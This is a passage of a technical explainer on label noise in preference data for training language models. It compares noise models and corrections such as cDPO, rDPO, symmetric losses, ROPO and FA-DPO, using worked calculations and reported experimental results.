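| Magnitude | Pairs that differ greatly in a distracting feature, such as the force at the joints | One answer full of jargon, the other plain |
| Margin | Pairs that the current reward model scores almost equally | Two answers with nearly equal scores |
| Hybrid | Pairs that rank high on a weighted mix of margin and another family | Two nearly identical answers with nearly equal scores |
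| Language model | Pairs that an AI rater judges wrongly | Mistakes by an AI judge |

For similarity noise, the example formula sets the flip rate to $\min(1, 1/d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the recordings. At a distance of 2, a quarter of the labels flip, and at a distance of 1 or less, all of them do. This is harsher than confusion, because a rater who can't tell two recordings apart should be wrong half the time, not every time. Margin noise is similarly harsh, since it flips every label below a threshold. The set of pairs below that threshold also changes as the reward model learns.

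The magnitude formula has a different problem. Let $\Delta$ be the first recording's average magnitude minus the second's. With the scaling used in the paper, the printed flip rate is

$$\sigma\big(\log(1+|\Delta|)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta)\big),$$

which is 80% for $\Delta = 3$ and 20% for the same pair in the opposite order. This contradicts the assumption that order doesn't matter. By the swap argument, the rate on every pair averages out to 50% if the order is random, however large the difference. The experiments inject noise at overall rates of 10% to 40%, so they can't have applied the formula to every pair as printed.

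Language-model noise has no formula because its errors come from real vision-language models acting as raters. The models erred mostly on similar images, so this noise resembles similarity noise.

Under similarity and margin noise, raters make mistakes when two options are hard to tell apart. Menon and colleagues consider this reasonable for human annotators, and it probably describes much ordinary confusion, but it doesn't describe misconceptions. The two replies about whether muscle turns into fat are easy to tell apart, and a rater who believes the myth may find the choice obvious. Magnitude noise comes closer because a conspicuous feature misleads the rater, but if it depends only on the size of the difference, it can't represent a consistent bias toward one kind of answer.

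### What speaks for each model

A uniform-flip model suits misclicks and lapses of attention that are unrelated to the content. It has only one unknown parameter, so it is hard to overfit, and it can be a reasonable choice when the trainer knows little about the raters.

Asymmetric flips add nothing for preference pairs in random order. They are more useful for ratings of single answers, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI used. These ratings have no second answer to swap with, so a noise model can use different rates for approving a false answer and rejecting a true one.

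The main argument for feature-dependent flips is that content plainly affects how often people make mistakes. Xu and colleagues point out that long answers demand more of a rater's attention, and that text a language model finds improbable is often hard for people to follow as well. The feature-dependent formula also shows when flips do the most damage:

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon(x))\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

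If $\varepsilon(x)$ stays below one half, $q$ and $p$ are on the same side of 50%. Menon and colleagues prove that the best classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best for the clean ones, even if the rate varies and is unknown. On the misconception pairs the rate is 0.7, so the factor $1-2\varepsilon(x)$ is −0.4 and the preference is reversed.

The guarantee also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) show what can happen without those assumptions. They simulated raters whose true preference was a direction in a space of features, fitted a linear model, and measured the angle between the learned direction and the true one. With clean labels the angle was about 9 degrees. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, it rose to 22 degrees with random flips and 34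 with flips tied to an irrelevant feature. Correcting for a single overall flip rate left both angles almost unchanged.

The rate can even differ for every pair, as in the model Luo and colleagues propose. This model covers reversed labels and ties, but it is flexible enough to fit any set of labels, so they assume that most comparisons are reliable. That assumption holds for the made-up set as a whole but fails on the misconception pairs.

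A bias term is the better choice when raters are drawn to something the trainer can name and measure, such as agreement, length or a confident tone. It can represent a consistent pull toward one kind of answer, and measuring the feature doesn't require knowing which answer is true. But it covers only the features in the formula, and *What Wins a Vote?* warns against treating the remaining score as pure skill. A positive $w$ also doesn't prove that raters are mistaken, since it may reflect their taste. A trainer could try to model misconceptions by letting $f$ measure how closely an answer matches popular belief, but popular beliefs are often true, so removing all of that preference would penalize many correct answers.

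One rater can be both biased and careless, and the two models combine easily:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,s + \varepsilon\,(1-s), \qquad s = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)+w\,(f(a)-f(b))\big)$$

The flip rate then accounts for slips in either direction, and $w$ for the pull towards a particular kind of answer.

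## Correcting with a single flip rate

The simplest corrections assume uniform noise, with one flip rate $\varepsilon$ below one half for every pair. (By the swap result, they also cover errors that depend only on the order of the answers.) To compare them, let $z$ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The ordinary loss on a pair, for a reward model or for DPO, is $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$. If the label is wrong, the trainer should have used $\ell(-z)$ instead, and the two differ by exactly $z$:

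$$\ell(-z) - \ell(z) = z$$

### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It mixes the loss with its reversed version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + \varepsilon z$$

A model shouldn't be certain about a label that has a 22% chance of being wrong. The ordinary loss on a single pair keeps falling as $z$ grows, so a model that memorizes its training data becomes increasingly confident in every label, including the wrong ones. The smoothed loss is lowest at $z = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is about 1.27 points for $\varepsilon = 0.22$, and rises beyond that.

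Smoothing limits overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the flips. If raters choose an answer with probability $q$, a model that fits many such labels under the smoothed loss predicts $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$. This is the uniform-flip formula with $q$ in place of $p$, so smoothing has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. In the earlier example, a 20% flip rate lowered a 90% preference to 74%, and smoothing lowers it further, to 64%.

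### Cancelling the flips on average

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO (rDPO) adapts a 2013 method for ordinary classification:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z$$

To see why this works, take a pair on which the model gives the clean choice a lead of $z$.

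1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the dataset records the clean label, and the loss is the formula above.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$ it records the opposite label, and $z$ and $-z$ trade places in the formula.
3. In the average of the two cases, $\ell(-z)$ has the coefficient $\frac{-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{1-2\varepsilon} = 0$, and $\ell(z)$ has the coefficient $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1$.

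This leaves only $\ell(z)$, the loss the clean label would have given. The trainer must know $\varepsilon$ but doesn't need to see any clean labels. With enough data, the model predicts $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which turns the 74% back into 90%.

The correction makes the loss more variable. If the model's lead on a pair is 2 points, the standard deviation of the loss caused by flips is about 1.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.22$ and 4.9 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights is at most proportional to

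$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of pairs. Matching the accuracy of clean labels therefore takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 3.2 times as many at a 22% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. This result is for a simplified model whose scores are linear in fixed features, and it assumes that the starting model's answers cover those features well. For neural networks, their bound doesn't shrink to zero as the data grows.

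The corrected figure also depends on the assumed flip rate. If raters choose an answer 74% of the time, assuming a rate of 0.05 gives 77%, 0.2 gives 90%, and 0.3 gives an impossible 110%. Published estimates of the rate differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 0.05 to 0.2 covers most real annotation, while *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found rates of 0.2 to 0.4.

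### Building the flips into the prediction

The trainer can also correct the model's prediction. If $\sigma(z)$ is the chance that an informed rater would make the recorded choice, then $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\sigma(-z)$ is the chance that the dataset records it. The trainer minimizes the negative logarithm of this second probability. This is how Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrive at the same loss, up to a constant:

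$$-\log\frac{e^{z}+a}{e^{z}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Wang and colleagues show that this loss still has its minimum at the clean preference, which is what matters for training, even though its average over flips doesn't equal the clean loss. Chowdhury and colleagues rejected it as biased because of that mismatch. Unlike the rDPO loss, it never falls below zero.

Wang and colleagues treat $a$ as a setting to tune. They assume that informed raters would always agree, and prove that in this case their loss still has the right optimum if the assumed rate is too high. A trainer can't rely on guessing high when informed raters would disagree. For example, if they would split 90 to 10, and flips reduce the majority to 74%, an assumed rate of 0.3 pushes the model's probability that the majority's answer is preferred to 100%. The model still ranks the two answers correctly,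 but it overstates the difference between them.

### Losses that need no flip rate

A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every $z$. The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-z)$, is symmetric with $K = 1$. This loss is 0.12 if the model favours the recorded choice by 2 points and 0.88 if it favours the other answer by 2 points. Nishimori and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with a symmetric one and call the method symmetric preference optimization (SymPO).

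Take again a pair on which the model gives the clean choice a lead of $z$. The average loss over flips is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\big(K - \ell(z)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ is the same for every pair, a model's average sigmoid loss on noisy labels is $1-2\varepsilon$ times its average on clean labels, plus a constant. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the multiplier is positive, so whichever of two models does better on clean labels also does better on noisy ones. The trainer doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$ to use this. For example, two models with clean losses of 0.20 and 0.30 have losses of 0.44 and 0.46 when 40% of labels flip. The gap is a fifth as large, so it takes more data to detect. The ordinary loss doesn't guarantee the same ranking, because $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$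 grows with the size of $z$, so flips raise the loss of confident models more than that of less confident ones.

Nishimori and colleagues also prove that minimizing a symmetric loss produces a reward model that ranks answers correctly, and that a correct ranking is enough for RLHF to improve on the starting model. They assume that data is unlimited, that flip rates are the same for all content, and that the answer most people would choose without flips is the better one.

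However, a symmetric loss recovers only the ranking. Whether 60% or 99% of raters prefer an answer, the loss is lowest when the model is certain that it is better. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary loss in their method, ROPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\Big(\ell(z) + \alpha\,\sigma(-z)\Big)$$

ROPO's main experiments use $\alpha = 14$, so the sigmoid term has 14 times the weight of the ordinary one. ROPO also alternates between training and discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each discarded prompt, it adds a new pair that compares one of the original answers with an answer from the model.

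### How strongly each loss pushes

The gradient weight of a pair, $-\,d\mathcal{L}/dz$, is how strongly the pair pushes the model towards the recorded choice. For DPO it is $\sigma(-z)$, for cDPO $\sigma(-z) - \varepsilon$, and for rDPO $\sigma(-z) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. The table gives the weights for $\varepsilon = 0.22$, with "flip-aware" referring to the loss of Wang and colleagues.

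| Model's lead for the recorded choice, $z$ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Flip-aware | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 1.27 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

rDPO doesn't reduce the influence of wrong labels. It pushes harder than DPO on every label, right or wrong, and Chowdhury and colleagues rely on the right labels outnumbering the wrong ones. When they do, the pushes add up in the right direction.

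The last row shows why rDPO can be unstable. The weight never falls below 0.39, however confident the model already is, so every pair keeps increasing the model's confidence in that pair's label. If each pair has only one label and the model is flexible enough to memorize them all, it can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by becoming more confident in every label, including the wrong ones. Its confidence stays limited only if similar pairs have opposite labels, whose effects counteract each other, or if the trainer stops early.

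The flip-aware and sigmoid losses give almost no weight to a label that the model strongly contradicts. This protects a correct model from raters' mistakes. But if the model has already learned a misconception from other labels, the losses will also discount the few labels that could correct it.

### Tests with injected flips

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers knew every clean label. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88, and cDPO, which smooths the labels, did worse at 0.83. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, where the scores were 0.94 with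 the unbiased loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with no correction.

They also tested the method on HH-RLHF with its original labels. The true flip rate was unknown, so they tried four values and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out labels, 0.1. With Llama-2-7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate by 51% over the starting model's, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. Choosing the rate this way is sound under uniform noise, because flips shrink every candidate model's measured accuracy towards 50% by the same factor. But if raters share a misconception, the held-out labels will contain it too, and the trainer may choose the rate whose model reproduces it best.

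Other groups found smaller benefits. Liang and colleagues compared rDPO with DPO in six settings, pairing two 7-billion-parameter models with three datasets. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO had the higher win rate in all six, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. With 20% flipped, it was ahead in three, and with no added flips, it was behind in all six.

ROPO did better than both in every setting, sometimes by a large margin. With Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and 40% flips, its win rate was 79%, compared with 35% for DPO. However, ROPO was already 22 points ahead on that dataset with no added flips. Errors in the original labels and ROPO's extra pairs may each explain part of that lead. In a test of the separate components with Mistral-7B, also at 40% flips, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and adding the discarding of pairs raised it to 88.1%. The loss therefore contributed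 about twice as much as discarding in this test, although the paper calls discarding the most effective part.

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counted as better. With 40% of the labels flipped, a network trained with the ordinary loss picked the larger digit 58% of the time, compared with 69% for the sigmoid loss and 71% for the ramp loss, both of which are symmetric. When fewer than half the labels are flipped, most are still correct, so a network trained with the ordinary loss should also learn to pick the larger digit given enough data. It probably did worse here because it trained for 100 epochs on only 10,000 pairs, which made it easy to memorize wrong labels.

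They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with reference answers for helpfulness. These are the average win rates over 10 seeds:

| Method | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
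| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO (loss only) | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss did best under heavy noise. On UltraFeedback, it led DPO by 5.2 points with 40% added flips, but it already led by 3 points with none. Resistance to the added flips therefore explains less than half of the 5.2-point lead.

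Nishimori and colleagues found that rDPO did no better than DPO even when given the true flip rate, but this result is hard to interpret because the formula in their appendix adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. Adding it turns rDPO into label smoothing with larger steps. The appendix also swaps the cDPO weights, which would train the model towards the rejected answers, so both errors may be misprints that don't match the code. The rDPO formula in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) has the same plus sign. Trainers can check their own implementation on a pair where the model strongly agrees with the label. The rDPO loss should be negative for that pair, while a smoothed loss is always positive.

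All the added flips in these experiments were random. They therefore test how well each method handles scattered slips, not shared misconceptions.

### The thousand pairs

Suppose the trainer sets $\varepsilon = 0.22$, the average flip rate in the made-up set of 1,000 pairs. In that set, raters choose the true answer 90% of the time on easy pairs and 30% of the time on misconception pairs, while informed raters would always choose it.

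On the misconception pairs, the unbiased correction gives the true answer a probability of $(0.30 - 0.22)/0.56 = 14\%$, which is further from the truth than the raters' 30%. It treats most of that 30% as flips and subtracts them. Smoothing gives $0.22 + 0.56 \times 0.30 = 39\%$, which is closer to the truth but still favours the false answer. A symmetric loss trains the model to match the majority, so the true answer's probability goes to 0%.

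On the easy pairs, the unbiased correction gives $(0.90-0.22)/0.56 = 121\%$. No model can predict a probability above 100%, so training never reaches a minimum. The average loss on these pairs is $\ell(z) - 0.214z$, where $z$ is now the true answer's lead, and it falls without limit as the lead grows. The impossible probability is also a sign that the flip rate isn't uniform, because uniform flips at 22% would cap every win rate at 78%, and these pairs have a win rate of 90%.

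The next table adds the effect on the language model, again assuming a starting model that is wrong 30% of the time and $\beta = 1$. Where a loss has no finite minimum, the table gives the limit that training approaches.

| Loss | True answer preferred, easy pairs | True answer preferred, misconception pairs | False answers after training, easy | False answers after training, misconception | False answers after training, all |
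|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 30% | 5% | 50% | 13.6% |
| Smoothing | 72% | 39% | 14% | 40% | 19.3% |
| Unbiased | 121% (no minimum) | 14% | 0% | 72% | 14.4% |
| Flip-aware | 100% | 14% | 0% | 72% | 14.4% |
| Symmetric | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.0% |

None of the corrections reduces the overall share of false answers. The unbiased, flip-aware and symmetric losses fix the easy pairs, which had few errors left, but make the misconception pairs worse. Smoothing helps a little on the misconception pairs but does more harm on the easy pairs, because it weakens every preference.

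Discarding pairs with a high loss, as ROPO does, would also backfire. Once the model agrees with the majority on every pair, the labels with the highest losses are the 80 wrong ones on the easy pairs and the 60 right ones on the misconception pairs. Discarding 200 pairs would remove all of these, leaving only labels that favour the false answer on the misconception pairs.

These calculations assume that the model can learn the two groups separately. A model that could only learn a general preference for true or false answers would learn to prefer true ones, since 78% of all the labels mark the true answer as better. Real models fall between these two cases, so the damage could be smaller than in the table.

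### When one rate is enough

A single rate is adequate when errors are scattered mistakes and most raters are right on every kind of pair. The trainer may then not need a correction at all. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed ordinary losses, including DPO, after a limited number of training steps. In their model, prompts form two clusters, and the response preferred in one is rejected in the other. If the clusters are tight and well separated, and there is enough data, the error rate on new pairs stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half. With looser clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The same factor appears in rDPO's guarantee, which makes sense because changing the loss can't restore information that the flips have destroyed.

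Im and Li's experiments agree with the theory. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements from Anthropic's evaluations, one about willingness to make acausal trades and the other about a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's internal representations separated the two sides of the first set more than three times as widely as those of the second. As the flip rate rose, accuracy began to fall much sooner on the second set than on the first, and the decline was almost linear. Im and Li left noise-robust losses to future work, so these experiments can't show how much a correction would have helped.

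Im and Li remark that if the flip rate varies between examples, their theorem still applies with the average rate. That is reasonable if the variation is unrelated to content, but with a misconception, the errors fall on the same group of prompts. As Luo and colleagues point out, cDPO and rDPO treat every comparison alike, so neither can handle those prompts differently.

If slips and misconceptions occur together, a trainer who wants a single rate should use the slip rate rather than the share of all labels that are wrong. The trainer could estimate the slip rate by checking labels on questions that nobody finds difficult. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the unbiased correction puts the rate of preferring the true answer at 100% on the easy pairs and 25% on the misconception pairs. False answers fall to about 11% overall, which is better than with no correction, but their share on the misconception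 pairs still rises from 50% to 56%.

A flip rate of 0.7 would correct the misconception pairs, since $(0.30-0.70)/(1-1.4) = 100\%$. The same rate gives −50% on the easy pairs, so the trainer would have to know which pairs to apply it to.

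## Estimating which labels are wrong

Several newer methods try to learn from the data how likely each label is to be wrong, so that training can discount or reverse the suspicious ones. Because the correct labels are unknown, these methods usually compare each label with the prediction of the model being trained. A label looks wrong if the model, after learning from all the other labels, predicts the opposite choice. This works only if the model has by then learned the right preference rather than the raters' mistake.

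### A flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues presented the most direct version, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), at AAAI 2026. It trains the language model together with a small flip model that predicts how often raters mislabel each kind of pair. As before, let $z$ be the language model's lead for the recorded choice and $p = \sigma(z)$ the probability it gives to that choice.

1. The loss on a pair is $-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon(x))\,p + \varepsilon(x)\,(1-p)\big]$. This is the flip-aware loss from the previous section, with a separate rate for each pair.
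2. The flip model is a logistic regression, $\varepsilon(x) = \sigma(\omega \cdot h(x) + \omega_0)$, with learned weights $\omega$ and $\omega_0$. The vector $h(x)$ holds the six features described earlier, which come from the answers' lengths, log-probabilities (Xu and colleagues call these perplexity) and implied scores.
3. Training starts with a warm-up on the ordinary DPO loss. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels, so the language model may already predict many clean labels correctly at this stage.
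4. The trainer then alternates between updating the flip model with the language model fixed, and updating the language model with the flip model fixed.

Raising $\varepsilon(x)$ lowers the loss when the language model gives the recorded choice less than a 50% chance, and raises the loss when that chance is above 50%. The flip model therefore learns which lengths, log-probabilities and scores go with labels that contradict the language model's predictions.

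The gradient weight of a pair is now

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon(x))\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon(x))\,p + \varepsilon(x)}\,(1-p).$$

| Model's lead for the recorded choice, $z$ | $\varepsilon(x) = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon(x) = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon(x) = 0.7$ | $\varepsilon(x) = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.00 | −0.02 |

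A pair with an estimated flip rate of one half has no effect. Above one half, its weight is negative, and the model learns the opposite of what the rater chose. A single rate for all pairs can't reverse some and not others. But the last row shows that the reversal has little effect once the model strongly favours the recorded choice, so a mistake the model has thoroughly learned stays in place even if the flip model correctly identifies it.

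### Results with injected flips

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. Accuracy in the table is the share of clean test pairs on which the model's implied score is higher for the answer labelled as preferred. The win rate is how often another language model judges the trained model's answer to be better than the starting model's.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
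|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 64.4% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 54.1% | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 69.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's accuracy is almost 17 points above the runner-up's, but its win rate is only 2.6 points higher. DPO's win rate is surprisingly good for a model that ranks test pairs barely better than chance. Gains in accuracy evidently don't translate directly into better answers, at least in a model this small. The benefit is clearer in larger models, where FA-DPO's win rate at 40% flips is 12 points above the runner-up's with Llama-3.1-8B and 14 points above with Mistral-7B.

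With no added flips, FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than the runner-up but had no advantage in win rate. This is the only part of the experiment with natural label errors, and the correct answers in the test come from the same GPT-4 scoring as the training labels. (The two conditions aren't directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues removed pairs with nearly equal scores before injecting flips but kept them in the run without flips.)

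FA-DPO stood out most on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which GPT-4 rewrote the preferred answers. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO had an accuracy of 98.8%, while no other method did better than 62%. The warm-up also made a large difference on this dataset, raising accuracy at 20% flips from 77–85% to 97–99%.

### Why the flips were recoverable

Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a random logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses. They flipped every pair to which this model gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. This made all the labels in one region of the feature space wrong and left the labels elsewhere unchanged. The single-rate methods did so badly because no single rate fits both regions.

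This test is also harder than one with random flips, and it is relevant in one respect, because the flipped pairs resemble a misconception that every rater holds. FA-DPO recovered the right preference on most of these pairs. The language model learned what a good answer looks like from the unflipped pairs and applied this to the flipped ones, while the flip model learned to recognize the region where labels were flipped. Xu and colleagues also made the task harder by giving the flip model only the length features in these runs, although the flips depended on other features as well.

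A real misconception is unlikely to be so easy to recognize. The two replies about muscle turning into fat can be equally long and fluent, and so can two replies about something everyone knows. If the features don't separate the misconception pairs from the easy ones, the flip model has to give both groups the same flip rate, and FA-DPO becomes a single-rate correction.

Suppose, more generously, that the features do separate the two groups in the made-up set of 1,000 pairs. The outcome then depends on the language model at the end of the warm-up. If it has fitted the raters' choices, it gives the true answer a 30% chance on the misconception pairs, exactly as the raters do. The best flip rate is then zero, and nothing gets corrected. If it has instead learned only a general preference for true answers, it gives the true answer 78% everywhere. To explain why raters choose the true answer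 only 30% of the time, the flip model needs a rate of

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.78}{1 - 2\times 0.78} \approx 86\%.$$

With that rate, the 78% preference for the true answer persists through the rest of training. In both cases, the flip model preserves whatever preference the warm-up produced.

The theory has the same gap. Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip rates are accurate, their loss has the same optimum on noisy labels as the ordinary loss has on clean ones. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly to the right rates if the language model already predicts clean preferences accurately. Each result assumes that one of the two models is already accurate, so neither shows that alternating between two inaccurate models makes both accurate.

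Xu and colleagues attribute noise mainly to external factors rather than errors of judgment, so they didn't set out to correct misconceptions either. FA-DPO is a plausible remedy for raters who get tired and careless when reading long answers, but the experiments don't test it against false beliefs.

### Outliers and unreliable raters

Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose, treats wrong labels as outliers. In their analysis, a label's influence on training is its usual DPO gradient times $p^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a setting with a default of 2. A label to which the model gives a 12% chance keeps about 1.4% of its usual influence, and a label with an 88% chance keeps 78%. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO and four of its variants, including cDPO and rDPO, lack this property of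 ignoring extreme outliers. (Their proof doesn't cover the sigmoid and flip-aware losses from the previous section, which do have it.)

After training, a formula estimates what share of the labels is wrong, and the method marks that share as wrong, starting with the least probable labels. On film reviews with 40% of labels randomly flipped, the default setting gave an estimate of only 24%, but 93% of the marked labels had been flipped. Raising $\gamma$ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%. A trainer who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which setting gives the better estimate.

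On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with no labels deliberately flipped, the estimated share of wrong labels was about 25%. Removing the labels marked as wrong improved the win rates of several training methods. The researchers read the removed examples and found many harmful requests for which both answers gave the requested information. Ranking two such answers is more or less arbitrary, so removing these pairs makes sense, but it doesn't identify raters' false beliefs.

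The method assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability. Even if that holds, the model in training may have learned a myth from most raters. Removing the least probable labels would then remove correct ones, as ROPO's discarding does in the same situation.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the reliability of each rater instead. If $\eta$ is the probability that a rater records the clean label, the probability that a particular label is correct is

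$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

For a rater with $\eta = 0.9$, the probability $w$ that the recorded label is correct is 90% when the model gives the recorded choice a 50% chance, 50% when the model gives it a 10% chance, and 16% when the model gives it a 2% chance. The language model then trains on the loss $w\,\ell(z) + (1-w)\,\ell(-z)$, and the rater's new reliability is the average $w$ over that rater's labels. The two steps repeat throughout training.

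RE-PO does find some obvious mistakes. In one pair, the prompt asked only for a category number. The preferred answer gave the right number but then added a series of unrelated problems, while the rejected answer gave the number with a one-line explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

The main experiments used datasets that don't identify the raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one rater. With one rater, the method reduces to the flip-aware loss with a learned rate of $1-\eta$. For Mistral-7B, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, from 28.5% to 35.5%. That result depends on setting the initial reliability to 0.9, since the win rate was about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified raters, the method improved on DPO by 3 points with Mistral-7B and 4.4 points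 with Llama-3-8B.

Knowing who supplied each label should help if some raters are careless and others aren't. It helps less with a shared misconception. Suppose an expert who is always right joins the raters of the made-up set, and the model has already fitted the majority's choices. Starting from $\eta = 0.9$, one update puts the expert's estimated accuracy at 95% and an ordinary rater's at 93%, although the ordinary rater is wrong on 22% of pairs. If the model stays the same, further updates move both estimates towards 100%. The expert's correct labels on pairs affected by the misconception don't raise the expert's estimate, because the model is wrong on those pairs.

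Cao and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's preferences match the clean ones exactly. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust incorrect labels. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, which started from models that already had reasonable preferences.

### Consistency checks and committees

Meta-reweighting uses a small network to set the weight of each pair in the DPO loss. Normally, the trainer tunes this network on a few clean labels to find weights that make the language model predict those labels well. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, prove that this method recovers the clean preferences under ideal conditions. They then replace the clean labels with a consistency check. A translation system translates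 the prompt into Chinese and back into English, and the weighting network learns to favour weights that keep the language model's preference the same for the original and back-translated prompts.

When 20% of the labels in a set of Reddit summaries were flipped at random, the network gave flipped pairs an average weight of 0.33 and other pairs 0.72. With 40% flipped in HH-RLHF, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, so it could hardly tell them apart. Qu and colleagues' method had a higher win rate than a version that used clean labels in four of six settings. But all the flips were random, so most labels on every kind of pair were still right and a few clean ones added little. Clean labels would help much more with a misconception, which the consistency check would probably miss. A model that has learned that muscle turns into fat is likely to favour the same answer after the prompt has been translated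 into Chinese and back.

An older approach uses outside judges to check the labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had eight leading reward models vote on the labels in HH-RLHF. All eight disagreed with the label on 7% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 19%. In one of the unanimous cases, the question was what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred the suggestion to ask the dog over the suggestion to buy it a bed.

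Yeh and colleagues also had three reviewers re-examine 40 pairs at each of four levels of agreement. Where the reviewers sided with a unanimous committee against the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to plain mislabelling. Their cleaning method therefore flips the labels that all eight models reject. It deletes the harmlessness pairs that five to seven models reject, because both answers are often bad, and keeps everything else. Llama-3-8B trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with the same model trained on the original data, although the test had only 100 prompts. The paper also reports that accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but the researchers tested each model on its own version of the test set, so cleaner test labels may explain part of the rise.

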